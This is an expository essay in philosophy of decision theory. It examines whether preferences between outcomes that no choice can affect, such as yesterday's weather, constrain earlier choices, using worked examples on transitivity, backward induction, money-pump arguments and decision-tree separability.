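# Whether preferences about outcomes that no decision can affect must make a difference to earlier choices

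## Preferences, plans and the question at issue

People often prefer one outcome to another when they could bring about neither. Ines, a gardener, comes home from a week away and hopes that it rained yesterday. She cannot change yesterday's weather, but her hope is still a preference in the ordinary sense, because she ranks a wet yesterday above a dry one. People also hope that a tossed coin fell heads, or that a brother has given up smoking, and philosophers have written a good deal about the wish that a painful operation were already over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds the examples of preferring to win one lottery prize rather than another and preferring one design of Paradise to another.

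Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, deals mostly with preferences that someone could act on. According to one argument, even a preference that nobody can act on will make a difference to what one ought to choose earlier, because rational preferences have to fit together and rational people plan ahead. The natural view, which this argument denies, is that such preferences affect only how Ines feels as she opens the garden gate.

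Yesterday's weather affects what Ines does next through her belief about it. If she thinks it rained, she can leave the hose alone. Now suppose two gardeners think it equally likely that it rained, and both want their beans to live. One hopes it rained, while the other hopes it was sunny because her niece got married yesterday. They have the same reason to water this morning. The question is whether the difference in their hopes could ever affect what they ought to do.

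### Outcomes, menus and trees

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. "Ines prefers X to Y" does not mean that X is better than Y. Philosophers disagree about whether the ranking is a disposition to choose, a judgement or something else, and this definition leaves that open. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y.

An outcome is a final result, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires its description to capture everything that the agent cares about. If Ines cares whether it rained yesterday, then yesterday's rain is part of the outcome of whatever she does today. If she cares what she turned down to get her dinner, that is part of the outcome too. Describing outcomes this fully allows many preferences that nobody could act on, whereas a description limited to things like money or meals would allow few.

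A menu is the set of options open at one point of choice. Transitivity requires that anyone with the preferences X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z also have X ≻ Z. Real people seem to violate this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who is weighing three jobs. Job A is fascinating and badly paid, job C is dull and very well paid, and job B is in between on both counts. Jay prefers A to B because the extra pay is too small to make up for the less interesting work, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But Jay prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large. These preferences form a loop, so no ranking of the jobs from best to worst can match all three.

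A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in order, with an outcome at the end of every branch. Ines's choices on Friday evening form a small tree. At six o'clock she can stay at home or take the bus into town. If she takes the bus, she chooses at seven between a concert and a film. She prefers the concert to staying at home, and staying at home to the film, so by transitivity she prefers the concert to the film.

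An agent who plans by backward induction predicts the last choice in the decision tree, then makes each earlier choice in light of that prediction.

1. At seven the menu is concert or film. Ines would pick the concert.
2. At six, given that prediction, taking the bus amounts to going to the concert. She prefers the concert to staying at home, so she takes the bus.

In a variant of the case, Ines prefers the film to the concert, but she still prefers the concert to home and home to the film. At six she knows that she would pick the film at seven, so she stays at home. She misses a concert that she prefers to staying at home and could have reached by bus. Her preferences form a loop, as Jay's do, and a defender of transitivity will object that she cannot rationally hold all three. Still, her choice at six depended on how she ranked the film and the concert, although they were not both options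 at six.

The method assumes that Ines's tastes do not change between six and seven, and that at seven she considers only the options still open to her. Gustafsson defends the second assumption against critics who think that a person can rationally stick to a plan that she would now prefer to drop.

### Preferring a place for where it leads

In the first version of the story, Ines prefers the bus to the sofa only because she wants to be at the concert and believes the bus goes there. Her preference for the bus is instrumental, meaning that it derives from another preference together with a belief. A non-instrumental preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, states the rule that connects the two. If you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and you have no intrinsic preference between the acts, then it is irrational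 to prefer the act with the worse result.

Discussions of preference can confuse which states an agent prefers with which moves it should make. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, describes an agent in state A who likes state C best, A next and B least, and who can get from A to C only through B. The agent should move to B, but this leaves open whether it prefers B to A. One can keep the original ranking and accept that a planner will sometimes move to a state it likes less. Or one can revise the ranking after planning so that it always matches the agent's moves. nostalgebraist favours the first option, because otherwise every new multi-step plan would count as a change in what the agent prefers, and nobody could say what the agent preferred without first knowing which moves were open.

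The choice of convention determines whether there can be preferences that nobody can act on. If a ranking exists only once the available moves are known, there is no fact about how Ines ranks two outcomes that none of her moves can reach, and so no preference whose influence on her earlier choices we could ask about. We therefore have to define the ranking first and the available moves second.

One reader replied to the post that states such as B are the wrong objects of preference, and that the agent should instead compare whole histories, such as staying in A for good and passing through B to C. nostalgebraist objected, correctly, that nobody ever faces a choice between complete histories of the world. The reader reasonably answered that one can leave out every detail to which the agent is indifferent, and that what remains is manageable. The reader's view also fits the definition of an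 outcome given above, which doesn't count a stopping place like the bus as an outcome.

The rest of this report concerns non-instrumental preferences between outcomes. Ines may hope for rain only for the sake of her beans. Her non-instrumental preference is then for live beans over dead ones, and she can act on it by using a hose. But she may instead just like the thought of rain having fallen on the garden while nobody was there, and a hose can't satisfy that preference.

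### Three ways to be out of reach

The claim that no decision can affect an outcome can mean at least three things, and whether preferences about that outcome must make a difference to earlier choices depends on which is meant.

"Outcomes that no decision can affect" may mean only outcomes that no decision at this point in the tree settles. At six o'clock Ines cannot choose between the concert and the film, but she can at seven, and her ranking of the two bears on what she should do at six. On this reading, preferences about such outcomes plainly must make a difference to earlier choices, and this is a familiar way to reason.

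A stronger reading is that no decision in this tree settles the matter, though one in some other tree would. Suppose that Ines is choosing between two raffle tickets at the same price, and the prizes are a bicycle and a trip to Florida. The red ticket has a 70% chance of winning the trip and a 30% chance of winning the bicycle, and the blue ticket has the reverse odds. She will never get to choose between the prizes, because her choice of ticket only shifts the odds and the draw decides. Still, she should buy the red ticket if she prefers the trip and the blue one if she prefers the bicycle. If only the red ticket is available, and she would rather have either prize than the price of the ticket, she should buy it whichever prize she prefers. So whether a preference between the same two prizes makes a difference to her choice can vary from one tree to another.

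On the strongest reading, no decision in any possible tree could settle the matter. Yesterday's rain is a less clean example of this than it looks. No tree that begins this morning has the rain on a menu, but one can imagine a tree that begins two days ago and includes an aeroplane for seeding clouds. A better case is one that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes over from Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. That looks like a loop. Maurice replies that there are really two ways of staying at home. To stay at home when the alternative was mountaineering would make him look a coward, while to stay at home when the alternative was Rome would not. With home split in two, his ranking is a straight line:

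home (Rome turned down) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering turned down)

By transitivity, Maurice must also prefer the home at the top of this list to mountaineering. But he could never choose between those two outcomes, because whenever mountaineering is an option, staying home is the cowardly kind. James Dreier, whose view Mamou discusses, asks Maurice to imagine the comparison anyway, and uses his answer to test whether his preferences are rational.

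This preference cannot affect an earlier choice in the way that the preference between concert and film did, because no later menu contains the pair, so there is no later choice between them to predict. One could add an earlier step at which Maurice chooses which of the two invitations to receive. But mountaineering would then be open to him at that step, and whether he still ends up with the innocent kind of home would depend on whether passing it over there counts as having turned it down. The preference is clearly connected to two others that Maurice acts on, for home over Rome and for Rome over mountaineering. If he told Dreier that he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home with Rome turned down, he would have to give up one of them.

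Broome calls preferences like the ones Maurice acts on "practical". A preference is practical if someone could offer the agent a choice between the two outcomes, and non-practical if no choice open to the agent can decide between them. The preferences for the concert over the film and for Florida over the bicycle are both practical. Maurice's imagined comparison is non-practical because of what the outcomes are. Ines's hope about yesterday is also non-practical, but only because yesterday has passed and gardeners can't control the weather.

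### Four claims

How closely, then, is preference tied to choice? Four answers are worth separating, and each ties them less closely than the one before.

- Direct choice: every preference is one that the agent could act on, because some possible menu holds both outcomes.
- Earlier choice: for every preference there is some tree in which what the agent ought to choose at an earlier point depends on it.
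- Constraint: every preference at least limits which other preferences the agent can rationally hold alongside it.
- Idleness: some preferences do none of these things.

Anyone who accepts Direct choice can easily argue for Earlier choice. The menu containing the two outcomes can be offered at seven o'clock, after a decision about whether to catch a bus at six. But Maurice is a counterexample to Direct choice unless its defenders deny either that he has two outcomes to rank or that his ranking is a real preference. Economists who define preference by choice will be tempted to deny that it is a real preference. Earlier choice might survive his example, and the raffle shows why it is the more modest claim. It requires only that the preference matter in one decision tree, however many others there are in which it doesn't.

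Constraint fits most naturally with the position that Broome calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational on its own, but some sets of preferences are, including those that violate transitivity. If transitivity applies to all preferences, Constraint follows, because someone who prefers X to Y cannot rationally, for any third outcome Z, also prefer Y to Z and Z to X. So Idleness can be true only if transitivity does not apply to some preferences.

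Preferences about outcomes that no decision can affect may have to be transitive, depending on why any preferences should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records arguments that differ in scope. According to one, preferences exist to guide choice, and a loop among three options gives no guidance to someone choosing from all three. That is a good reason to keep loops out of one's practical preferences, but not to worry about a loop among three designs of Paradise. Donald Davidson argued instead that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", much as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". If he was right, preferences among the designs of Paradise must be transitive too.

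Even then, Constraint may hold too easily to be of much interest. Somebody who ranks a garden Paradise above a city and a city above a library must rank the garden above the library, but nothing in their daily life need change as a result. Maurice's case is more significant because his imagined comparison limits preferences that he acts on. Some preferences seem to make no practical difference, whatever one thinks about transitivity. Suppose that Ines would slightly prefer, other things equal, that an even number of raindrops fell yesterday rather than an odd number, and that she ranks nothing between the two. That preference could be reversed without changing any of her other preferences or, it seems, any choice she will ever make.

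## The argument from transitivity and planning

The main argument that preferences about unreachable outcomes matter to earlier choices starts from the premises that rational people have transitive preferences and plan ahead. Following it requires distinguishing what an agent prefers from what the agent should do next, as nostalgebraist did in *a confusion about preference orderings* (May 2025).

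### Arrows and open doors

nostalgebraist draws preferences as arrows between states, so that an arrow from A to C means that the agent prefers C to A. A solid arrow means, in addition, that the agent can move straight from A to C. A dashed arrow means that the agent has the preference but can't make the move. The states include everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no extra taste for one route over another.

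People who use such diagrams tend to assume that an agent moves only along the arrows. But planners sometimes detour through worse states, so keeping the assumption requires turning each arrow to match the move a planner would make. The direction of each arrow then depends on which moves are available.

An example shows what is wrong with that. Ines has a free afternoon and could spend it in a shopping arcade (A), a bookshop (B) or a café (C). Considering each place for its own sake, she prefers the café to the bookshop and the bookshop to the arcade, so C ≻ B ≻ A. She is standing on a corner and has time to walk to the arcade or the bookshop, but not both. The only way into the café is through a door at the back of the arcade.

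- If the door is open, Ines would go through it once she got to the arcade. Walking to the arcade therefore amounts to going to the café, which she prefers to the bookshop, so she walks to the arcade.
- If the door is locked, walking to the arcade means an afternoon in the arcade. She prefers the bookshop, so she goes there.

Ines's choice on the corner changes when the caretaker locks the door, even though her ranking of the three places doesn't. She thinks the arcade is the dullest throughout. If the arrows had to match her moves, we would have to say, wrongly, that she prefers the arcade to the bookshop until the door is locked, and the bookshop to the arcade afterwards.

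As nostalgebraist points out, the usual mathematics of sequential decisions avoids this muddle because it has separate terms for the things the diagram mixes up. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is in itself, whether or not the agent can get there. A transition function records which moves lead where. A value function measures how good it is to be in a state, given where the agent can go next, and a policy is what the agent does. Suppose that only the place where Ines ends up counts, and that the rewards are 3 for the café, 2 for the bookshop and 1 for the arcade. The value of being in the arcade is then 3 with the door open and 1 with it locked, while the value of being in the bookshop is 2 either way. Locking the door therefore reverses the order of the values but doesn't change the rewards, which give what this report calls her non-instrumental ranking.

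How far ahead Ines can see also matters. *Preference at First Sight* (2016) models agents with limited foresight by ranking every history, or sequence of actions so far, including those that stop halfway. An agent who cannot see to the end of the tree has to judge the points it can see. If Ines has never heard of the door, she will compare an afternoon in the arcade with one in the bookshop, and she will choose the bookshop even on days when the door is open. So the same ranking can lead to different first moves, depending on which moves are open and how many of them she knows about.

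### Preferences first, moves second

One reader of the post defended decision theorists' normal practice of first stating the agent's preferences between outcomes, and then separately stating which outcomes the agent can affect in a given problem. nostalgebraist favours the same order, and the locked door example is a good enough reason to agree.

Another reader held that a preference compares only the alternatives that an agent might be able to enact. If that is right, nobody has a preference between two outcomes that no decision could offer, and the argument below does not apply to such pairs. Someone else in the discussion called the assumption plausible, but noted that the best-known argument against looping preferences seems to compare what an agent has with what it might get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another as taking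 it to be "more desirable or choice-worthy". This definition could support either side, because yesterday's rain can be desirable but it is odd to call it choice-worthy.

A third suggestion was that the solid arrows should be transitive, so that anyone who can go from A to B and from B to C gets a solid arrow from A to C. This confuses what an agent can reach with what she prefers. If Ines can walk to the arcade and then through the door, she can get to the café, even if her preferences are muddled. Transitivity of preference is a requirement she could fail to meet. nostalgebraist's own answer was that the agent may care about delay, in which case going to C by way of B is worth less than going there directly.

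One reply gave a formula that defines preferences without mentioning moves at all. Call a complete way that things could be a world, written ω, and call any set of worlds an event. Given the agent's probabilities P and a utility U for each world, the utility of an event E is the average over the worlds in it, weighted by how likely each would be if E were true:

U(E) = Σ P(ω | E) · U(ω), summing over the worlds ω in E

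The agent prefers E to another event F when U(E) is greater than U(F). Suppose that Ines cares only about her beans, and counts live beans as 10 and dead beans as 0. If it rained yesterday, they have a 90% chance of being alive, and if it was dry, 50%. Rain then has a utility of 9 and dry weather a utility of 5, so she prefers rain, and nothing in the calculation refers to what she could do about it. (This preference is instrumental, because it comes entirely from the beans. If E contains just one fully described world, the probabilities drop out and only her liking for that world is left.)

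The formula yields transitive preferences because it represents them with numbers, and "greater than" is transitive among numbers. No such numbers exist for an agent whose preferences form a loop, so the formula is not evidence that preferences between unreachable outcomes have to be transitive. nostalgebraist makes the same point about reward functions.

### The argument, step by step

Omar lives in the same town as Ines and has different tastes. The café now has a street entrance. It opens only on Sundays, the arcade opens only on Saturdays, and the bookshop opens on both days. Omar gets one day off each weekend, and his employer decides which. If he gets Saturday, he has to choose between the arcade and the bookshop, and if he gets Sunday, between the café and the bookshop. He never gets to choose between the arcade and the café. He doesn't care which day of the week it is.

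He has this Saturday off, and at noon he can catch a bus north or a bus south. The northbound bus arrives at one o'clock at a square where he can go into the arcade or stand in a car park. The southbound bus stops at the bookshop.

1. Omar prefers the arcade to the café (A ≻ C), although no decision will offer him one against the other.
2. He prefers the café to the bookshop (C ≻ B).
3. Rational preferences are transitive. So if Omar is rational, he prefers the arcade to the bookshop (A ≻ B).
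4. Rational people plan ahead. If one move would lead to A, given the choices that Omar would make later, and another would lead to B, and he has no preference between the moves themselves, then he makes the move that leads to the outcome he prefers.
5. The northbound bus would lead to the arcade, because at one o'clock he would choose it over the car park. The southbound bus would lead to the bookshop.
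6. So at noon Omar must take the northbound bus.

If Omar instead prefers the café to the arcade, and his second preference stays the same, he might rank the café first, the arcade second and the bookshop last, in which case he should go north. Or he might rank the café first, the bookshop second and the arcade last, in which case he should go south. Both rankings are transitive, so his preferences about the café no longer settle which bus he should take at noon. They settled it before, and the only one that has changed is between two places that he will never choose between.

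Step 4 combines the rule about means and ends in *Can a Humean be moderate?* with backward induction. In the language of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Omar's choice at noon is "effectively" between the arcade and the bookshop, although his immediate options are two buses. Some philosophers deny that rational people have to plan in this way.

The "must" in step 6 is conditional, because Omar has to go north only if he keeps the preferences in steps 1 and 2. Suppose that he is at the bus stop and finds that he would rather go to the bookshop than the arcade. His three preferences now form a loop, and transitivity doesn't determine which one he should drop. He could come to prefer the arcade to the bookshop. He could also decide that he likes the café better than the arcade, or less than the bookshop, and then go south without violating transitivity.

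Step 3 also needs transitivity in its full form. The rule in *Can a Humean be moderate?* is slightly weaker. It says only that anyone who prefers A to C and C to B may not also prefer B to A. Omar could obey that rule without preferring the arcade to the bookshop, because he might be indifferent between them. Or, like someone in *Money-Pump Arguments* who cannot compare an apple with an orange, he might neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent. The weaker rule would still limit his preferences, since he could not prefer the bookshop to the arcade, but it would let him take either bus instead of requiring the northbound one.

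### One combination in four

To see how much a single preference of this kind rules out, suppose for now that Omar can compare any two options and is never indifferent between them. Once his preference between the arcade and the café is fixed, two comparisons remain: the bookshop with the arcade, and the bookshop with the café. Each can go two ways, which makes four combinations.

| Preferences involving the bookshop | If arcade ≻ café | If café ≻ arcade |
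|---|---|---|
| arcade ≻ bookshop and café ≻ bookshop | transitive | transitive |
| bookshop ≻ arcade and bookshop ≻ café | transitive | transitive |
| arcade ≻ bookshop and bookshop ≻ café | transitive | loop |
| bookshop ≻ arcade and café ≻ bookshop | loop | transitive |

Whichever way Omar ranks the arcade and the café, exactly one of the four combinations of his other two preferences forms a loop with that ranking. Reversing the ranking changes which combination does. The count doesn't depend on his being unable to choose between the arcade and the café, since fixing any one of the three preferences excludes one of the four combinations of the other two.

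If we let Omar be indifferent, there are nine combinations instead of four, because each comparison involving the bookshop can now go three ways. With the arcade above the café, the bookshop can go above both, level with the arcade, between the two, level with the café, or below both. These five combinations are transitive. Full transitivity excludes the other four, while the weaker rule against loops still excludes only one.

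Transitivity rules out a larger share of the possible preferences when there are more places to compare. Suppose Omar compares each of ten other places with both the arcade and the café. Taken separately, those comparisons can go in about a million ways (4 to the power of 10). If he prefers the arcade to the café, only 59,049 of these (3 to the power of 10), or a little under 6%, are compatible with transitivity.

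I wouldn't read too much into that percentage, because it counts every combination as equally worth having. An excluded combination always ranks some third outcome below the one the agent likes less and above the one the agent likes more. If the agent likes the two almost equally, the agent will rarely be tempted to do that. Ines's preference for an even number of raindrops yesterday excludes one combination in four for any third outcome. But she ranks almost anything she cares about well above or well below both kinds of yesterday, so she loses nothing she wanted to keep.

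### When there is no go-between

Omar can choose the bookshop over the arcade on some weekends and over the café on others, so the bookshop connects two outcomes that he never chooses between. No option connects a wet yesterday with a dry one in this way. If it rained yesterday, every option Ines has this morning includes a wet yesterday, so she cannot choose any of them over an option that includes a dry one.

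The argument still applies, but it needs two out-of-reach preferences instead of one. Suppose Ines prefers a wet yesterday with coffee today to a dry yesterday with tea today, and prefers a dry yesterday with tea today to a wet yesterday with tea today. By transitivity, she prefers a wet yesterday with coffee to a wet yesterday with tea. If it rained yesterday, she faces that choice at breakfast and should have coffee. Neither preference alone would require this. For instance, someone who just prefers dry yesterdays to wet ones, whatever they drink today, can drink either.

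### Why the unreachable pair should obey transitivity

So far the argument has assumed transitivity. The best-known defence of it is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with cyclic preferences worse off by their own standards. nostalgebraist doubts that money pumps show what people think they show. If the states include everything the agent cares about, going from A to B to C and back to A does no harm, because the agent is back where it started. The agent loses only if it pays for each trade and can't get the money back, and someone who plans ahead can foresee this.

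One reader illustrated this with a customer whose preferences among three pizzas form a loop. A waiter offers her a fixed number of swaps at a dollar each. If she knows how many offers are coming, she refuses all but the last and pays one dollar for a pizza she prefers to the one she had. nostalgebraist concludes that the pump works only on agents who can't plan, and that such agents would also miss harmless detours like Ines's walk through the arcade.

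This is right about a simple series of swaps, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works on people who plan. One of its examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three, and who prefers less sugar when there is no difference to taste. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, though, and has a sweet tooth. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose that the drinker is holding a cup with one lump and knows that up to three offers are coming, each of which ends the matter if accepted:

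1. Pay ten pence to keep the cup with one lump.
2. Swap it for a cup with two lumps.
3. Swap it for a cup with three lumps.

The drinker reasons backwards from the third offer. The drinker would accept that offer, so refusing the second means ending up with three lumps. The drinker prefers two lumps to three, and so would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with two lumps. If having one lump rather than two is worth more than ten pence to the drinker, the drinker pays. By refusing all three offers, the drinker could have kept the same cup without paying.

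So planning does not protect the drinker against this pump. But the pump uses all three of the drinker's preferences, including the preference for three lumps over one, which determines the choice at the last offer. Without that last choice, the drinker has no reason to expect to end up with three lumps, and the rest of the reasoning fails. Suppose that Omar's preferences form a loop, with the arcade above the café, the café above the bookshop and the bookshop above the arcade. To pump him in this way, somebody would have to offer him a choice between the arcade and the café, which by hypothesis he will never face.

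Gustafsson argues that if a combination of preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because whether people are rational shouldn't depend on their luck. The arcade and the café could have opened on the same day, and then someone could have money-pumped Omar. By this principle, his cyclic preferences are irrational even though the actual opening hours prevent this.

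The principle doesn't help with pairs of outcomes that could not appear together on any menu, such as Maurice's mountaineering trip and his evening at home after turning down only Rome. Gustafsson accepts that the pump is impossible for a loop that depends on such a pair, and responds by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. Someone who rejects those limits needs a different reason to think that a preference between such outcomes must be transitive with the others. Davidson's claim that transitivity is part of what "prefers" means would be one, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to make a trade.

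### A limit on preferences, and a gap before conduct

If transitivity applies to every preference, then the claim called Constraint in the previous section is true. Omar's preference for the arcade over the café limits which other preferences he can rationally hold with it, including some that he acts on. This is enough to refute the view that we can add or remove out-of-reach preferences without ever having to check the rest.

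It is much less clear that the preference affects what Omar does. He takes the northbound bus because he prefers the arcade to the bookshop, and he would take it for the same reason if he had never heard of the café. If he changed his preference between the arcade and the café but kept both of his preferences about the bookshop, he would go to the same places. If he can't keep both without violating transitivity, he may act differently, but only because one of the preferences he acts on has changed too.

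A defender of the argument can reply that people don't always have the relevant preference before they face a choice. Omar may never have compared the arcade with the bookshop before this Saturday. He knows that he would enjoy the arcade more than the café, and he remembers choosing the café over the bookshop, so he works out that he should go north. His preference between the arcade and the café, which he never chooses between, has then helped him decide to take the bus. I think people do sometimes decide this way. But the preference made a difference only because of how Omar happened to reason, and his preferences would be just as transitive if he had compared the arcade with the bookshop directly.

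Somebody watching the bus stop also couldn't easily tell whether Omar had the preference. Suppose his sister also ranks the bookshop last but prefers the café to the arcade. She has the same employer and days off as Omar. They catch the northbound bus together every free Saturday and go to the café every free Sunday, and they may argue on the way about whether the café or the arcade is better.

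## What the argument assumes about rational planning

The argument about Omar's buses has two premises, transitivity and planning ahead, and these depend on other assumptions. Omar has to be able to compare the places where he might end up, and his tastes have to last from noon until he gets off the bus. He also has to predict what he will do at one o'clock, and when that time comes he has to choose based on the options still open to him. Philosophers have disputed all of these assumptions, and some of their objections would allow him to go south.

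### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story about a corrupt dean in 1955 who has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. Suppose that the candidate, Ruth, weighs prestige against pay much as Jay weighed interest against pay in his three jobs, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. Ruth accepts each swap because she prefers the new contract, and she ends up with A again and $60 less.

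Like the pizza customer, Ruth can protect herself by looking ahead. She would accept the third swap, so if she makes the second, she will end up with A and be $60 poorer. If she stops after the first, she will have C and be $20 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she stops after one swap.

For a time, many philosophers concluded that foresight protects people whose preferences form a loop. Rabinowicz had argued this himself before he found, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, that a persistent exploiter can overcome this protection. Suppose the dean will call three times, and if Ruth turns down a swap, he will offer it again on the next call. On the last call she will accept whatever swap he offers, because nothing comes after it. Knowing this, she accepts on the second call too, and on the first, because refusing would only leave her one step further back in the loop. She loses the full $60 despite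 having planned ahead.

Gustafsson relies on a shorter pump, of the kind that caught the coffee drinker. Ruth is holding A and knows that up to three offers are coming, each of which ends the matter if she accepts it:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

Ruth reasons backwards, as the drinker did, and sees that refusing the first offer would lead to B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept by saying no three times. Gustafsson holds that knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational. Since Ruth's preferences force her to do this, he concludes that they are irrational.

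Rabinowicz accepts that people like Ruth will lose money, but he doubts that this makes their preferences irrational, because there can be good grounds for a loop. A shopper might compare three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Between any two boxes she can see a difference in only one colour, and she prefers the box with the nicer shade. If the first box beats the second on red, the second beats the third on blue, and the third beats the first on green, she has a loop even though each comparison was sensible. Rabinowicz also compares Ruth to someone who expects to be brainwashed. That person is right to distrust their future beliefs, yet a bookmaker can exploit them by offering some bets before the brainwashing and others after it. The comparison is imperfect because the bookmaker profits from a change in what the customer believes, while Ruth wants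 the same things at every offer.

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a loop. Suppose that Omar prefers the arcade to the café and the café to the bookshop, but is indifferent between the bookshop and the arcade. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a loop by adding a small cost. Suppose the arcade now charges ten pence, little enough that Omar still prefers it to the café. Since he was indifferent between the bookshop and the free arcade, he should prefer the bookshop to the paid arcade. He now prefers the paid arcade to the café, the café to the bookshop, and the bookshop to the paid arcade, so a trader can pump him as the dean pumped Ruth. One could reply that Omar might remain indifferent between the bookshop and the arcade despite the charge, just as a dollar need not settle a choice between trips to Austin and Boston. Gustafsson answers that such indifference is open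 to the same pump as an inability to compare options.

### When two options resist comparison

A person who can't compare an apple with an orange still prefers getting the apple to getting the apple and losing a penny, but she can't rank either option against the orange. Her preferences are therefore incomplete.

Gustafsson thinks that such gaps are irrational too, and he has a pump for them. Suppose that she is holding the apple and knows that these offers will come in order, with each of the first three ending the matter if she accepts:

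1. Pay one penny and keep the apple.
2. Pay two pennies and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for the orange, free of charge.
4. Either keep the apple for free or pay a penny for the orange.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the free orange at the third offer, she might therefore pay for it later, and she can't get anything she prefers to it. So she would take it. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the orange and the apple less two pennies. She can't compare these, so she might pay the two pennies. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore pay two pennies later, and she can't get anything she prefers to the apple less one penny. So she pays one penny for an apple that she could have kept for nothing.

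This reasoning assumes a cautious kind of planning, which makes it irrational to risk a worse result with no chance of a better one. Someone who is sure she would keep the apple at the fourth offer can object that she runs no risk. Gustafsson answers that taking the orange then would not be irrational either, and that the rationality of her first choice can't depend on which she later happens to do. This answer is less convincing than the case against loops, because if her prediction is right, she refuses every offer and keeps her apple and all her money, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

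Another complaint is that complete preferences would require an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can work out any sum someone enters without storing every sum. On this view, Omar can prefer the arcade to the bookshop before he has ever compared them.

### Steady tastes and foresight

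The pumps assume that people's preferences stay the same from one offer to the next. Critics object that people may revise their preferences, and that if Ruth stops preferring C to A when she sees the offers coming, the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson replies that she escapes by giving up the loop in her preferences, which is what the argument recommends.

Ruth's steady tastes also count against a comparison that the philosopher Brian Hedden draws with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither is irrational. Perhaps Ruth at the first offer and Ruth at the third are like these players, and she isn't irrational either. But the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, and Ruth wants the same things throughout.

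Omar's argument requires only that he can predict his later choice, whatever tastes produce it. If he expects to be tired at one o'clock and to choose the car park because it has a bench, he can take that into account at noon. A change of taste is a bigger problem for the money pump. If Ruth's tastes changed between offers, each of her choices might serve the tastes she had at the time, and an avoidable loss would no longer be a sign that her preferences at any one time were at fault.

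For the pumps to show that Ruth is irrational, she must have steady tastes and know in advance what the dean will offer, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't irrational. She must also expect to choose rationally later. The economist Ken Binmore objected that backward induction makes people predict rational choices even at points that they could reach only by choosing irrationally. If Ruth has just turned down a swap that she ought to have accepted, she may have no reason to expect to be rational the next time the dean calls.

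This is a serious problem for the pump with the persistent dean. The shorter pump avoids it, because accepting any of the three offers ends the matter. Gustafsson shows this by elimination:

1. Suppose that Ruth could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. At the second offer she would still trust herself to take C at the third, and she prefers B to C, so turning down B would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition.
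2. Suppose that she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would take B there, because step 1 shows that turning it down would be irrational. Foreseeing this at the first offer, she would prefer to pay $20 and keep A, so turning down the first offer would be irrational. This is a contradiction too.
3. So, given her preferences, it is irrational for Ruth to turn down the first offer.

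Omar's trip north requires only the prediction that at one o'clock he would rather go into an arcade than stand in a car park.

### Three guests at a party

The remaining assumption is decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach, not on earlier plans or missed opportunities.

In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed describes a party where the host offers each guest a glass of wine, then offers a second to those who accept the first. Suppose a guest who considers the whole evening in advance ranks one glass first, none second and two last, but takes two when the choice is just between one and two. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares three kinds of planner on a decision tree of this shape. Each planner violates a different one of three conditions that Verbeek takes from the philosopher Edward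 McClennen.

| Planner | What she does | Result | Condition she violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look ahead to her later choice | Plans on one glass, accepts it, then accepts a second | Two glasses | A plan that is acceptable at the start should stay acceptable as she carries it out |
| Plans by backward induction | Foresees accepting the second glass, so declines the first | No wine | She should get what she would pick in a single choice among all the results |
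| Sticks to her plan | Accepts the first glass and declines the second | One glass | She should treat each later choice as if it were a new one (separability) |

The guest who sticks to her plan gets what she most wanted, but Verbeek thinks this doesn't show that hers is the rational way to plan. Following David Velleman, he objects that choosing a method of choice by its results already relies on some method of choice, and so begs the question.

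Ruth could try the same thing by resolving to refuse all three offers and then doing so. But at the third offer, she prefers C to A. If she keeps A while still preferring C, she acts against her own preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. If making the plan changed what she prefers, her preferences no longer form a loop. If it left her unable to accept, she began with the option of binding herself in advance, which the original problem doesn't include. She might instead have come to care about sticking to her plan for its own sake, but he sees no reason why she should, since her reasons for making it no longer apply.

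The economist Mark Machina offers a more sympathetic case against separability. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she could still give it to either child. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat fairly won is a different outcome from one handed out arbitrarily. This reply saves separability by including part of the past in the description of the outcome. That is reasonable here, but the principle would be empty if there were no limits on what such descriptions could include.

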